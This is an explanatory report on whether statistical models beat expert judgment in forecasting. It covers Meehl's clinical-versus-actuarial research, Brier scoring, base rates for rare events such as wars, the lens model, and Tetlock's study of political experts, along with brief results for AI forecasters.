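# When statistical models beat expert judgment in political and military forecasting

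## What is being compared, and how forecasts are scored

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s over whether a trained person or a fixed formula makes better forecasts, a question they call clinical versus statistical prediction. In expert, or "clinical", judgment, a person weighs the information in their head. A statistical model, which the older literature also calls actuarial or mechanical, is a fixed rule that always turns the same inputs into the same forecast. The rule may be fitted to past cases or simply set in advance. In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected the existing comparisons, on matters such as parole and psychiatric treatment, and found that the formula almost always did as well as the person or better.

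It is less clear whether that finding carries over to politics and war. Governments and armies want forecasts of elections, court rulings, civil wars, campaigns and each other's decisions, and people have mostly supplied them. Statistical models now exist for several of these. There are also AI forecasters, which are large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text) that give probabilities for questions put in words. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ongoing ForecastBench test, judged in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best of them had probably matched superforecasters, the most accurate 2% or so of volunteers in an American forecasting tournament.

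### Five answers to one question

Suppose a foreign ministry asks whether state A will attack state B within the next six months.

An expert on A would consider the troops near the border, what the leader has publicly staked on the dispute, the weather, and how the last crisis ended. Much of this is case-specific information, meaning facts about the case that the model does not use. The expert's answer might be "unlikely" or, if the ministry asks for a number, 15%. How the expert got from the facts to the number is mostly hidden, and a colleague with the same facts may well say 40%.

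A base rate is how often an event happened among past cases. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, listed every pair of countries in every year since the Second World War. Of 303,814 such pair-years, 1,042 were at war, or 0.34%. That count includes wars already under way, so the rate of new attacks is lower still. Most of the pairs are countries that have almost nothing to do with each other, such as Burkina Faso and St. Lucia, which is King and Zeng's example. Counting only neighbours, or only pairs that include a major power, gives a higher rate but answers a different question. The set of past cases chosen as comparable is called the reference class, and no rule determines which one is right for a given pair of countries.

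A statistical model is meant to improve on a single count by using the differences between pairs of states. Williford and Atkinson (2020), in *A Bayesian Forecasting Model of International Conflict*, built one for the Western Hemisphere using logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. The inputs include the balance of power between the two states and its change since the previous year, their types of government, alliances, shared membership of international organisations, and the number of earlier disputes, which carried by far the most weight. The inputs leave out troop movements and the data are yearly, so the model would give the same probability for A and B on the eve of an invasion as in a quiet month of the same year. Its forecasts also differ slightly from what the ministry wants to know, because they cover "militarized interstate disputes",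 which include shows of force and quarrels over fishing rights as well as attacks. Gleditsch and Ward (2013), in *Forecasting is Difficult, Especially about the Future*, thought that most such models predict poorly because they leave out what the two states are quarrelling about. Adding the contested issues improved their forecasts of cases outside the data used to build the model.

A pooled crowd forecast combines many people's probabilities. The simplest method is to average them, but Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, describe how their own tournament team gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then "extremized" the result, for example by pushing an average of 30% down towards 10% or 70% up towards 90%. They did this because a plain average understates what people know collectively if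 many of them each hold a different piece of good evidence. Extremizing was unnecessary for teams of superforecasters, who had already shared what they knew. A prediction market instead combines opinions through trading. When a contract that pays $1 if A attacks sells for 10 cents, the crowd's probability of an attack is about 10%.

An AI forecaster would take a question in words, search the news, write out reasons on both sides and return a probability, often the average of several runs. It doesn't fit neatly into either of the older categories, expert judgment and statistical models. It reads what an expert reads and can be run on a thousand questions as easily as a formula, but it can give different probabilities for the same question on different runs.

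### Meehl's rules for a fair contest

Mellers and colleagues restate Meehl's two conditions for comparing experts with formulas. The expert and the formula must have access to the same data, and the researcher must check the formula on an independent sample. The second condition, the out-of-sample test, guards against overfitting. A formula with enough adjustable weights will fit chance features of the cases used to build it and then fail on new ones. Williford and Atkinson met this condition by fitting their model to the years up to 1989 and testing it on 1990 to 2001.

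Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, counted only studies in which both sides forecast the same cases. They excluded comparisons in which the expert could "reserve judgment" on hard cases while the formula had to answer all of them. One side could have more information, provided that it also had everything the other side had. In most of their studies the expert had more, which biases the comparison in the expert's favor and so undermines it only if the expert wins.

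In politics these rules are hard to keep. The analyst reads this morning's cables while the model uses yearly figures, so when the analyst wins, nobody can tell whether the analyst weighed the evidence better or had more of it. Often there is no model to compare with the analyst. Mellers and colleagues had none for most of the questions in their tournament, and they use the Syrian civil war to explain why. A psychiatrist's formula can draw on thousands of patients, but history happens only once, and earlier civil wars are fewer and less alike than patients. Even the outcome can be in doubt. In 2023 analysts still disagreed about whether the uneasy truces in parts of Syria counted as a cessation of hostilities, and a ceasefire forecast cannot be scored until someone decides whether a ceasefire occurred.

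Current contests also fail to compare forecasters on the same cases. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment objects that superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while AI systems now answer entirely different ones, with a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, but it describes the design fairly. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) comes closer to a same-case comparison, since it sets expert, crowd and AI probabilities side by side on political questions. But the forecasts were made on different dates, and later forecasters had seen more news.

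### Scoring a probability

If the expert says 15% and A does not attack, that one case cannot show whether the expert was right. A score over many cases can, and the usual one is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if there is no attack (0.2 squared) and 0.64 if there is one (0.8 squared). Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

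Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters their best (lowest) expected score when they report what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% and reports 20% can expect a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Reporting 10% raises the expected score to 0.17, and reporting zero raises it to 0.20. In general, someone who believes p and reports f expects p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is smallest when f equals p. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the unsquared gap would push everyone towards forecasts of 0 or 100%.

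Two versions of the Brier score are in use, and they differ by a factor of two. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier added up the squared gaps between forecast and result for every possible outcome, "rain" and "no rain" alike, so his scale runs from 0 to 2. Most recent work counts only the event itself and runs from 0 to 1. On Brier's original scale, a 20% forecast of an attack that doesn't happen scores 0.08, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. This report uses the 0-to-1 scale unless stated otherwise. ForecastBench now also reports the Brier Index, which Kučinskas and colleagues define as 1 minus the square root of the 0-to-1 score, written as a percentage. Perfect forecasts get 100% and always forecasting 50% gets 50%, but the index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right.

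A Brier score mixes two separate virtues. Calibration means that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, works through 64 invented forecasts:

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
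|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

Calibration is the match between the first column and the last. It is perfect at 75% and poor at 0%, where two of the eight "impossible" events took place. The average squared mismatch is 0.012. Discrimination is how far the last column spreads around the overall rate of 47% (30 events in 64), and the average squared spread is 0.061. The difficulty of the questions, which no forecaster can alter, is 0.47 × 0.53, or 0.249. The Brier score is the mismatch minus the spread plus the difficulty (0.012 − 0.061 + 0.249). It comes to 0.199 when calculated from the unrounded figures.

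Someone who forecast 47% every time would score 0.249 on these questions, with perfect calibration and no discrimination. The 0.199 means little without that baseline. Brier made the same comparison with ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on his scale, which runs from 0 to 2. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who always said 30% would have scored 0.42.

On real questions, a simple baseline can account for much of a forecaster's apparent success. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave language models only the wording of questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search. Four of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on events after their training data ended, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. But always forecasting the questions' base rate, the share that ended in "yes", scored 0.216, so more than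 half of the models' gain over 50% was available to anyone who knew that rate. Li and colleagues calculated the rate afterwards; a forecaster at the time would have had to estimate it. The models date from 2025 and had no access to news, so these results are weak evidence of how well AI forecasters can do at their best.

### Rare events

Because attacks are rare, a model can catch most of them and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose attacks occur in 1% of cases, and a model has a hit rate of 80%, meaning it catches 80% of attacks, but wrongly flags 20% of the peaceful cases. In 1,000 cases, it would flag 8 of the 10 attacks and 198 of the 990 peaceful cases, so only about 4% of its 206 alarms would be right. For half of its alarms to be right at the same hit rate, it could wrongly flag only 8 of the peaceful cases, fewer than 1%.

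The 80% is the share of attacks that the model gave an alarm for, and the 4% is the share of alarms that were followed by an attack. People confuse the two. Meehl and his colleague Rosen noticed this mistake among psychologists in 1955, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a later article on the subject. Accuracy is also misleading, because this model is right in 800 of the 1,000 cases, while a model that never sounded an alarm would be right in 990. The alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability of attack from 1% to 4%, and without an alarm the probability falls to 0.25%.

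Williford and Atkinson's test shows the same thing with real disputes. It covered 3,900 pair-years from 1990 to 2001, of which 33 had disputes. The model issued 352 warnings and caught 27 of the 33 disputes (82%), so only 7.7% of its warnings were correct. Its discrimination was excellent, since a randomly chosen pair-year with a dispute had a higher probability than a randomly chosen one without in 94% of comparisons. Disputes occurred in 0.85% of pair-years, so forecasting 0.85% every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.008. The model's score of 0.11 was much worse, although Williford and Atkinson took it as a sign of strong performance.

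To help the model learn, they removed peaceful cases from the training data until disputes made up half of it. As a result, the model's probabilities were too high, as though half of all pair-years ended in a dispute. King and Zeng had already described corrections for this kind of sampling. If the true rate is 1%, a raw output of 50% should become 1%, and a raw 90% should become about 8%. The correction doesn't change the model's ranking of cases, which was already good.

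Williford and Atkinson defend the false alarms by arguing that missing a conflict is worse. That is reasonable if an alarm leads to a phone call from an embassy, but much less so if it leads to mobilisation. Reporting a hit rate alone is indefensible. In a test of conflict escalation, *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) found that a Llama language model with 70 billion parameters caught every escalation in the least-reported conflict zones. But only about a quarter of its alarms were right, and it would have got the same figures by answering "yes" every time.

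### Events, wars and decisions

The baseline a model must beat, and whether one can be built at all, depend on the kind of event being forecast. Coups, outbreaks of civil war and disputes between states recur in many countries over many years, so forecasters can calculate a base rate and fit a model to past cases. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues used the onsets of instability worldwide from 1955 to 2003 and could distinguish countries headed for instability from stable ones two years ahead, with over 80% accuracy. As the arithmetic above shows, that figure is not the share of warnings that came true.

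For forecasts of a war's course, such as how long it lasts, how many people die, or who holds which town next month, the natural benchmark is the no-change forecast, which assumes the next period will look like the last one. If a front line stays put in 19 months out of 20, predicting no movement is right 95% of the time, so a model that is right 90% of the time does worse. But the no-change forecast always misses the month when the line moves, which is the month that matters most.

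Forecasters also try to predict a state's intentions, meaning what its government has decided or would decide, as distinct from what it is able to do. The people who know may be hiding these intentions or may not have made up their minds. Past cases are less useful here, but they still help. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* (Zellner, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on decisions in eight conflict situations. Experts who followed a fixed procedure of listing analogous conflicts and rating how similar each one was got 46% right, compared with 32% without the procedure.

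The ministry's question about A and B belongs to two of these kinds. Attacks recur across all pairs of states, so a model can rank the pairs by risk. But an attack between A and B this spring depends on a decision by a handful of people, and the base rate is very weak evidence of which way they are leaning.

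## Formulas against experts in medicine, hiring and psychology

The evidence for formulas comes from decisions that institutions make repeatedly about different people, such as whether to parole a prisoner, admit a student, hire an applicant or treat a patient. Grove and Meehl trace the first comparison to Illinois in 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each of 3,000 parolees, including the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many of the facts experts thought favourable, giving each the same weight. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted who would do well on parole. They were slightly better than the count at predicting successes and much worse at predicting failures. They also left a sizable share of cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every parolee.

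In 1941 Wittman similarly used a scale to predict the outcome of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. It combined 30 ratings from patients' histories and examinations, some as impressionistic as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale predicted the outcome correctly for 81% of 343 patients, while the hospital's psychiatrists were right for 45%. The staff also judged the outcomes, which probably inflated the psychiatrists' figure.

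Two years later Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation at predicting new students' grades. The equation used only the student's aptitude score and high school record. The counsellors had both of those, several more tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women but less accurate for men, for whom the equation explained 8 percentage points more of the variation in grades.

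Meehl's 1954 book drew on about 20 such studies. He counted one as a win for the experts, but it contained a statistical error and was really a tie. In 1989 Meehl and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, cited nearly 100 studies with much the same result in the journal *Science*. One of their examples was Lewis Goldberg's rule for telling neurosis from psychosis, which added three scores from a standard personality test and subtracted two others. It was right about 70% of the time. The 29 clinicians who read the same test results averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%.

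### What the meta-analyses found

The broadest count is a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) that Grove and colleagues published in 2000 and that Grove and Meehl had already summarised. It covered 617 comparisons from 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Grove and colleagues called a study a tie if the difference in accuracy was smaller than the difference between 50% and 60% right, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. A correlation is 0 when forecasts have no relation to outcomes and 1 when the two line up perfectly. Formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, experts were more accurate in 8, and 64 were ties.

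Mellers and colleagues put the formulas' average advantage at 0.12 and call it small but consistent. On Grove and Meehl's scale, 0.12 means that where the expert is right 50% of the time, the formula is right about 62% of the time. Whether that is small depends on how many decisions are made. Ties also favor the formula in practice because it is cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision.

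Experience and professional training made little difference to how well the experts did. In most of the 136 studies the experts had more information than the formula, but it helped them surprisingly little. Grove's team found that experts did worse relative to the formula when the data included a clinical interview, so interviews seem to have hurt their predictions.

Grove and Meehl could find nothing in common among the experts' eight wins, and attributed them to chance and to the experts' extra information. The extra information is a weaker reason to discount the wins than they suggest. It matters if the aim is to compare two ways of weighing the same facts, but a ministry that wants the best forecast has no reason to discount an analyst's win because the analyst knew more.

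The gap was similar for mental health practitioners alone. In a 2006 review, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found 67 studies spanning 56 years. In the 48 comparisons from the most rigorous of these studies, formulas were 13% more accurate than practitioners.

The gap is wider in hiring. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), pooled 17 studies with 25 samples of employees and students. They matched the information on each side as closely as they could and never let the formula use anything the expert lacked. These are the average correlations between forecasts and results:

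| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, and the exception was a set of faculty ratings of 38 students. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that a firm hiring three in ten applicants loses about a quarter of the good hires its tests and interviews could have added if experts, rather than a formula, combine the results.

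Some of the formula's lead comes from overfitting. One study of 35 employees reported a correlation of 0.78 for a formula that used six kinds of information and 0.35 for the assessors, but the formula would be unlikely to do as well on another 35 people. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. The figures in the table are close to those from the more generous correction, which suits a firm that keeps refining its formula as results come in. Under the stricter correction, which suits a formula fitted once and then applied to new people, the formula lost its lead on two of the five outcomes but did not fall behind the experts on either.

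### The lens model

Psychologists explain these results with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik set out in the 1950s. An employer cannot see an applicant's future job performance directly, so they judge it through a "lens" of cues, such as test scores and the impression the applicant makes.

To apply the model, a researcher takes a set of past cases and fits two formulas to the same cues. One predicts the outcome. The other predicts what the expert forecast, so it describes how the expert usually weighs the cues. Ledyard Tucker showed in 1964 that the expert's accuracy then splits into two parts:

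r = G · Re · Rs + C · √(1 − Re²) · √(1 − Rs²)

- r is the expert's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the expert's forecasts and the outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the first formula's predictions and the outcomes. It measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the second formula's predictions and the expert's actual forecasts. It measures how consistently the expert weighs the cues.
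- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the expert usually gives the cues about the right weights.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if the expert tends to depart from habit in the right direction, for example because of a fact that is not among the cues.

Suppose that Re is 0.6, Rs is 0.7 and G is 0.9. This expert has nearly the right weights but applies them inconsistently, giving an applicant's work history great importance on Monday and hardly any on Thursday. If C is zero, the expert's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38, compared with 0.60 for the best formula. Most of the gap comes from inconsistency, since raising Rs to 1 would bring the expert's accuracy to 0.54.

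C has to make up the difference. The two square roots multiply to 0.57, so each 0.1 of C adds about 0.057 to the expert's accuracy, and C must exceed about 0.39 for the expert to beat the formula's 0.60. Kuncel and colleagues report that C is typically zero or very small, citing Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 paper *Determinants of linear judgment*, which analysed 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. Karelaia and Hogarth call the judges' average accuracy fairly high, but the judges had little to add to the cues that a formula could already use.

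### Models of the expert, and equal weights

Someone could make the forecast behind the 0.54 in the example by applying the formula that describes the expert's habits to every case and ignoring what the expert says about each one. Psychologists call this method bootstrapping. The formula keeps the expert's weights, including any mistakes in them, but removes the inconsistency. Goldberg tried bootstrapping in 1970 with the 29 clinicians who had read the personality tests, and the models of the clinicians were generally more accurate than the clinicians. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann argue that the method looks even better when an analysis corrects for flaws in the underlying studies, such as measurement error.

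Dawes went further in a 1979 article, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He compared the judges and the models of the judges with formulas whose weights nobody had estimated at all. In one kind he drew the weights at random and made sure only that each had the right sign, so that a better test score always counted in the applicant's favour. In the other kind he put all the cues on a common scale and weighted them equally. These are some of his correlations with the outcome:

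| Outcome | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (861 patients) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (90 students) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students (111 students) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The model of the judge did no better than random weights on two of these tasks and barely better on the other, so the judges' sense of how much each fact mattered added almost nothing to the accuracy of the predictions. The judges did know which facts to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and equal weighting keeps only that knowledge.

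Equal weights work because useful cues tend to go together. Strong applicants usually have both good grades and good references, so shifting weight from one to the other hardly changes the ranking. Fitted weights are better in principle, but with 90 or 111 cases they reflect a good deal of chance variation in the sample. With 861 patients, they clearly outperformed equal weights. Grove and Meehl report that fitted weights also did better than simple sums across the 136 studies, as one would expect when researchers have plenty of data.

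Kuncel and colleagues advise employers who have too few staff to fit a formula to take weights from published research or a panel of experts and apply them the same way to everyone. This advice matters for any field with few past cases. The same method would work for a question about war if experts could agree on which cues to use and whether each makes the outcome more or less likely.

### Broken legs

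Meehl never claimed that people should always follow the formula. In his example, a formula based on facts such as age and occupation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Then the researcher learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Obviously the professor will stay at home. Psychologists call a rare, decisive fact of this kind, which the formula leaves out, a broken-leg cue. Meehl took up the problem again in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*

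Grove and Meehl reject the argument that "broken legs", unusual facts that the expert knows and the formula omits, are too rare to matter. Each kind may be rare, but there are so many kinds that together they could make up a sizable share of cases. Grove and Meehl argue instead from track records. When the expert and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases in which they disagree. Experts who were usually right when they departed from the formula would beat it overall, and since they don't, their departures must usually be wrong.

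Strictly, this follows only for the 64 studies in which the formula did better. In the ties, the departures must have been right about half the time. As Grove and Meehl point out, most departures may have nothing to do with broken legs. Many are just the inconsistency that Rs measures. An expert could be right about every true broken leg and still do worse than the formula overall. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated broken-leg departures from inconsistency.

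Overriding the formula correctly takes strong evidence. Odds of 84 to 16 are a little over 5 to 1, so a cue must be more than five times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go out before "stays at home" becomes the better forecast. A hip cast easily meets that standard. If looking tired at lunch is twice as common among those who stay at home, it lowers the professor's chance of going only to 72%, and the forecast remains "goes".

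Experts also see broken legs that aren't there. Suppose 1,000 professors have the same 84% forecast, and ten of them have a real broken leg, so the formula is wrong about all ten. The expert spots nine of the ten but also wrongly sees a "broken leg" in 5% of the other 990 cases, or about 50 people. About 42 of those 50 go to the cinema, as the formula predicted. If the expert overrides the formula in all 59 cases, 17 forecasts become right and 42 become wrong. The overrides would do more harm than good if the expert made more than about 13 false sightings, which is only 1.3% of the 990 cases.

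A forecaster who gives probabilities can do better by lowering the forecast only part of the way. Of the 59 people flagged, 42 go to the cinema, or 71%. On those cases, sticking with 84% gives a Brier score of 0.22, dropping to zero gives 0.71, and lowering the forecast to 71% gives 0.21. So even this unreliable expert has some useful information, but it justifies lowering the forecast by 13 percentage points, and the expert lowers it by 84.

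Grove and Meehl blame selective memory for how often people override formulas. Experts remember when a formula was wrong and a hunch would have been right, but forget the hunches that would have spoiled a correct forecast. They quote the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote that "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss". People can also find special features in any case if they look, but finding one doesn't show how often it has mattered before. Some people simply distrust algorithms.

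Two studies suggest that experts who can see a formula's answer would do better to follow it more often. In a 1984 study by Leli and Filskov that Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe, a formula detected progressive brain impairment from test results with 83% accuracy, while experienced clinicians working alone reached 58%. Seeing the formula's conclusion raised the clinicians' accuracy to 75%, still below what they would have achieved by copying it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) followed 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with worse hires. If they had mostly been acting on relevant facts that the test missed, their hires should have been better.

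Grove and Meehl conclude that an expert should override the formula only in clear-cut cases, with a high threshold for what counts as one. They say the hip cast is so convincing because anyone can check that it is there and everyone agrees about how it affects a person's mobility. Neither is true of an impression that an applicant "lacks drive."

### When intuition deserves trust

Some experts do have good intuitions. The psychologist Gary Klein had spent years studying them, including fire commanders who sized up a burning building in seconds and nurses who sensed an infection in a premature baby before the blood test showed it. In 2009 he and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career studying errors of judgment, published an article on when to trust an expert's intuition, subtitled *A Failure to Disagree*.

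Kahneman and Klein settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular patterns to learn, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses on a ward for premature babies meet both, since they see many babies and learn within a day or so whether one was ill. The expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people feel sure when the story they have formed is coherent, which can happen on very little evidence.

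Kahneman and Klein also cite a list by James Shanteau, according to which experience produces skill in livestock judges, chess masters, test pilots and insurance analysts, but not in clinical psychologists, personnel selectors, court judges and intelligence analysts. The best-documented cases of formulas beating experts therefore involved people who, by this account, had poor conditions for learning. A recruiter never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done, and may wait years to learn how the hired ones did.

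Kahneman and Klein expect a formula to do better than a person where patterns are real but weak, because it can find those patterns across many cases and apply them every time. They also expect it to do better in very regular settings, where people go wrong only through lapses of attention.

### Objections

Critics have raised many objections since 1954, but few have been about the numbers. Even Dana and Thomas (2006) begin *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction* by admitting that more than 50 years of research has been one-sided in favour of formulas.

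*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) compared diagnostic rules with doctors' judgment and attributed the differences mainly to the cut-off each used for a positive diagnosis. A doctor who dreads missing a heart attack will send many healthy people for tests, and so will have more false alarms than the rule but fewer missed cases. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. This objection applies to those of the 136 studies that reported only the percentage of correct calls. It applies much less to the correlations in Kuncel and colleagues' analysis, which depend on how well the forecasts rank people and mostly do not depend on a cut-off.

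Clinicians often object that statistics describe groups and that their patient is an individual. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and may choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five. The odds matter even though the prisoner will play only once. Grove and Meehl take more seriously the problem of choosing a reference class, the group whose rate is applied to the individual. Meehl, then 75, used his own chance of dying within the year as an example. It rose when he counted his damaged heart valve, fell when he counted his daily five-mile walk, and rose again when he counted another heart problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group that still has enough members to give a stable rate. But ten yes-or-no facts already divide people into 1,024 groups, so a forecaster soon has too few people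 in each.

A formula can use a nurse's note or a hunch about character if somebody records it as a rating, as Wittman's psychiatrists did. Other critics object that the important facts are qualitative and no formula can use them. Coding does lose some detail, but Grove and Meehl argue that if the lost detail improved forecasts, the experts who still had it would have beaten the formulas in more studies.

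Grove and Meehl accept that a formula built in one clinic will lose some accuracy in another, but one that starts out 20% better than the clinicians and loses 10% is still ahead. The clinicians' own rules of thumb also came from elsewhere, and nobody checked whether they worked in the new clinic. If only one or two clinicians in a hundred have beaten the formula, a clinician without a scored record of predictions has no good reason to claim to be one of them.

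Grove and Meehl criticize people who say they use both methods, because the two can conflict. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the committee predicts the opposite, the school must still either admit or reject the applicant. This argument holds for yes-or-no decisions but not for probabilities. A forecaster who gets 20% from a model and 40% from an expert can forecast 30%, and an average of the two is sometimes more accurate than either.

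The most important objection for politics is that these studies should have compared formulas with crowds. Mellers and colleagues note that the debate was mostly about individuals, and that the average of a crowd is usually more accurate than most of its members. The lens model helps explain why, because one person's inconsistencies are partly random and tend to cancel out when many people's forecasts are combined. This has much the same effect as raising Rs. Kuncel and colleagues did include some group judgments, which also lost to the formula, but those assessors had discussed the cases together, so their judgments were not averages of independent forecasts.

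There may also be unpublished studies that came out differently. Kuncel and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think missing results would more likely favour the formula.

### What carries over to politics

Mellers and colleagues saw a shortage of comparable cases for the Syrian civil war, and the shortage is worse for a nuclear strike. They offer the Cuban Missile Crisis as the precedent for whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, but 1962 was very different from 2023. Elections and court rulings look much more like parole because they recur, their results are public, and researchers can code much of the relevant information from records.

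Stable relationships are harder to count on in international politics than in hiring. Kuncel and colleagues argue that a hiring formula survives change partly because the qualities that make a good manager have hardly altered in decades. They also argue that a formula keeps most of its predictive power unless a weight turns from positive to negative, which they say nobody has observed in hiring. In international politics, even the sign of a weight may be uncertain, since a troop build-up can precede an attack or deter one. Equal weighting doesn't help in such cases, because the forecaster must still know whether each cue makes the event more or less likely.

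People also respond to forecasts about them. A job applicant may flatter the interviewer, but a government can conceal its plans, bluff, or change its mind because its opponent has seen the attack coming. This weakens the feedback that Kahneman and Klein say experts need. If an analyst warns of an attack, the army mobilises, and no attack follows, the analyst cannot tell whether the warning worked or was wrong. Most political feedback is also slow, and an analyst who covers one country may see only one war in a career.

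In political forecasting, the shortage of cases makes it hard both to build a formula and to become an expert. Human judgment is also inconsistent there, as it is in other fields. Mellers and her colleagues studied why training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together had improved forecasts in their geopolitical tournament. They were surprised to find that more than half of the improvement came from a reduction in noise, the random scatter in people's forecasts. Very little of the older evidence suggests that political experts would avoid the faults of psychiatrists and recruiters.

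Fields may differ in how much outside knowledge experts have and how much they need to beat a formula. In the example above, the expert needed a C of 0.39 to beat a formula with an accuracy of 0.60. If the cues in a yearly dataset on wars were much weaker and the best formula reached only 0.30, an expert with the same weights and the same inconsistency would need a C of just 0.16. Zellner and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from 288 publications on forecasting of all kinds. Neither people nor quantitative methods were better everywhere, and the result depended partly on the quantity and quality of the data.

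An analyst who follows A and B every day will sometimes know a fact that the yearly data cannot contain. An intercepted order to attack on Thursday, if genuine, is a strong reason to override the model's forecast, while a harsher tone in the leader's speeches is a weak one.

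## Political experts scored over many years

Meehl's successors could score psychiatrists and recruiters because hospitals and firms kept records. Nobody kept comparable records for political experts until Philip Tetlock, a psychologist then at Berkeley, began collecting their forecasts in the 1980s. He collected them for almost 20 years and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 participants commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, and included journalists, foreign policy specialists, economists and intelligence analysts. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience.

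Accounts differ on how many forecasts the experts made. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) gives about 29,000, while Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner give about 28,000 in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. *the dismal performance* (2010) gives 82,361, which probably counts every probability separately, since each forecast consisted of three probabilities and a third of 82,361 is about 27,450.

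### The questions and the rival rules

Most questions offered three possible outcomes. For example, a government could lose ground, hold its position or gain strength at the next election, or economic growth could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Other questions were about whether apartheid would end peacefully or Quebec would secede from Canada. Experts answered questions inside and outside their own specialty, and Tetlock scored them on calibration and discrimination.

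Philip Tetlock also used several mechanical rules to make the same forecasts as the experts. The crudest gave each outcome one chance in three, which he compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. Another gave each outcome a probability equal to its base rate. A third predicted that the recent past would continue.

The most elaborate methods compared with the experts were autoregressive distributed lag models. "Autoregressive" means that the model forecasts a quantity partly from its own past values, and "distributed lag" means that it also uses past values of other quantities, whose effects may take time to appear. For example, an invented model might forecast next year's growth as 1%, plus half of this year's growth, minus a fifth of this year's interest rate. In a real model, the researcher estimates these weights from past data. If growth is 3% and the interest rate is 5%, the invented model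 forecasts growth of 1.5%. If its errors have followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point, that forecast implies a 60% chance of growth below 1.75%, a 36% chance of growth between 1.75% and 3.25%, and a 4% chance of growth above 3.25%.

### How the experts did

The experts barely beat random guessing and did slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Distributed lag models beat them by a wide margin. The experts were no more accurate inside their specialty than outside it, and years of experience made no difference. Berkeley psychology undergraduates, who represented the general public in the study, did worse than random guessing.

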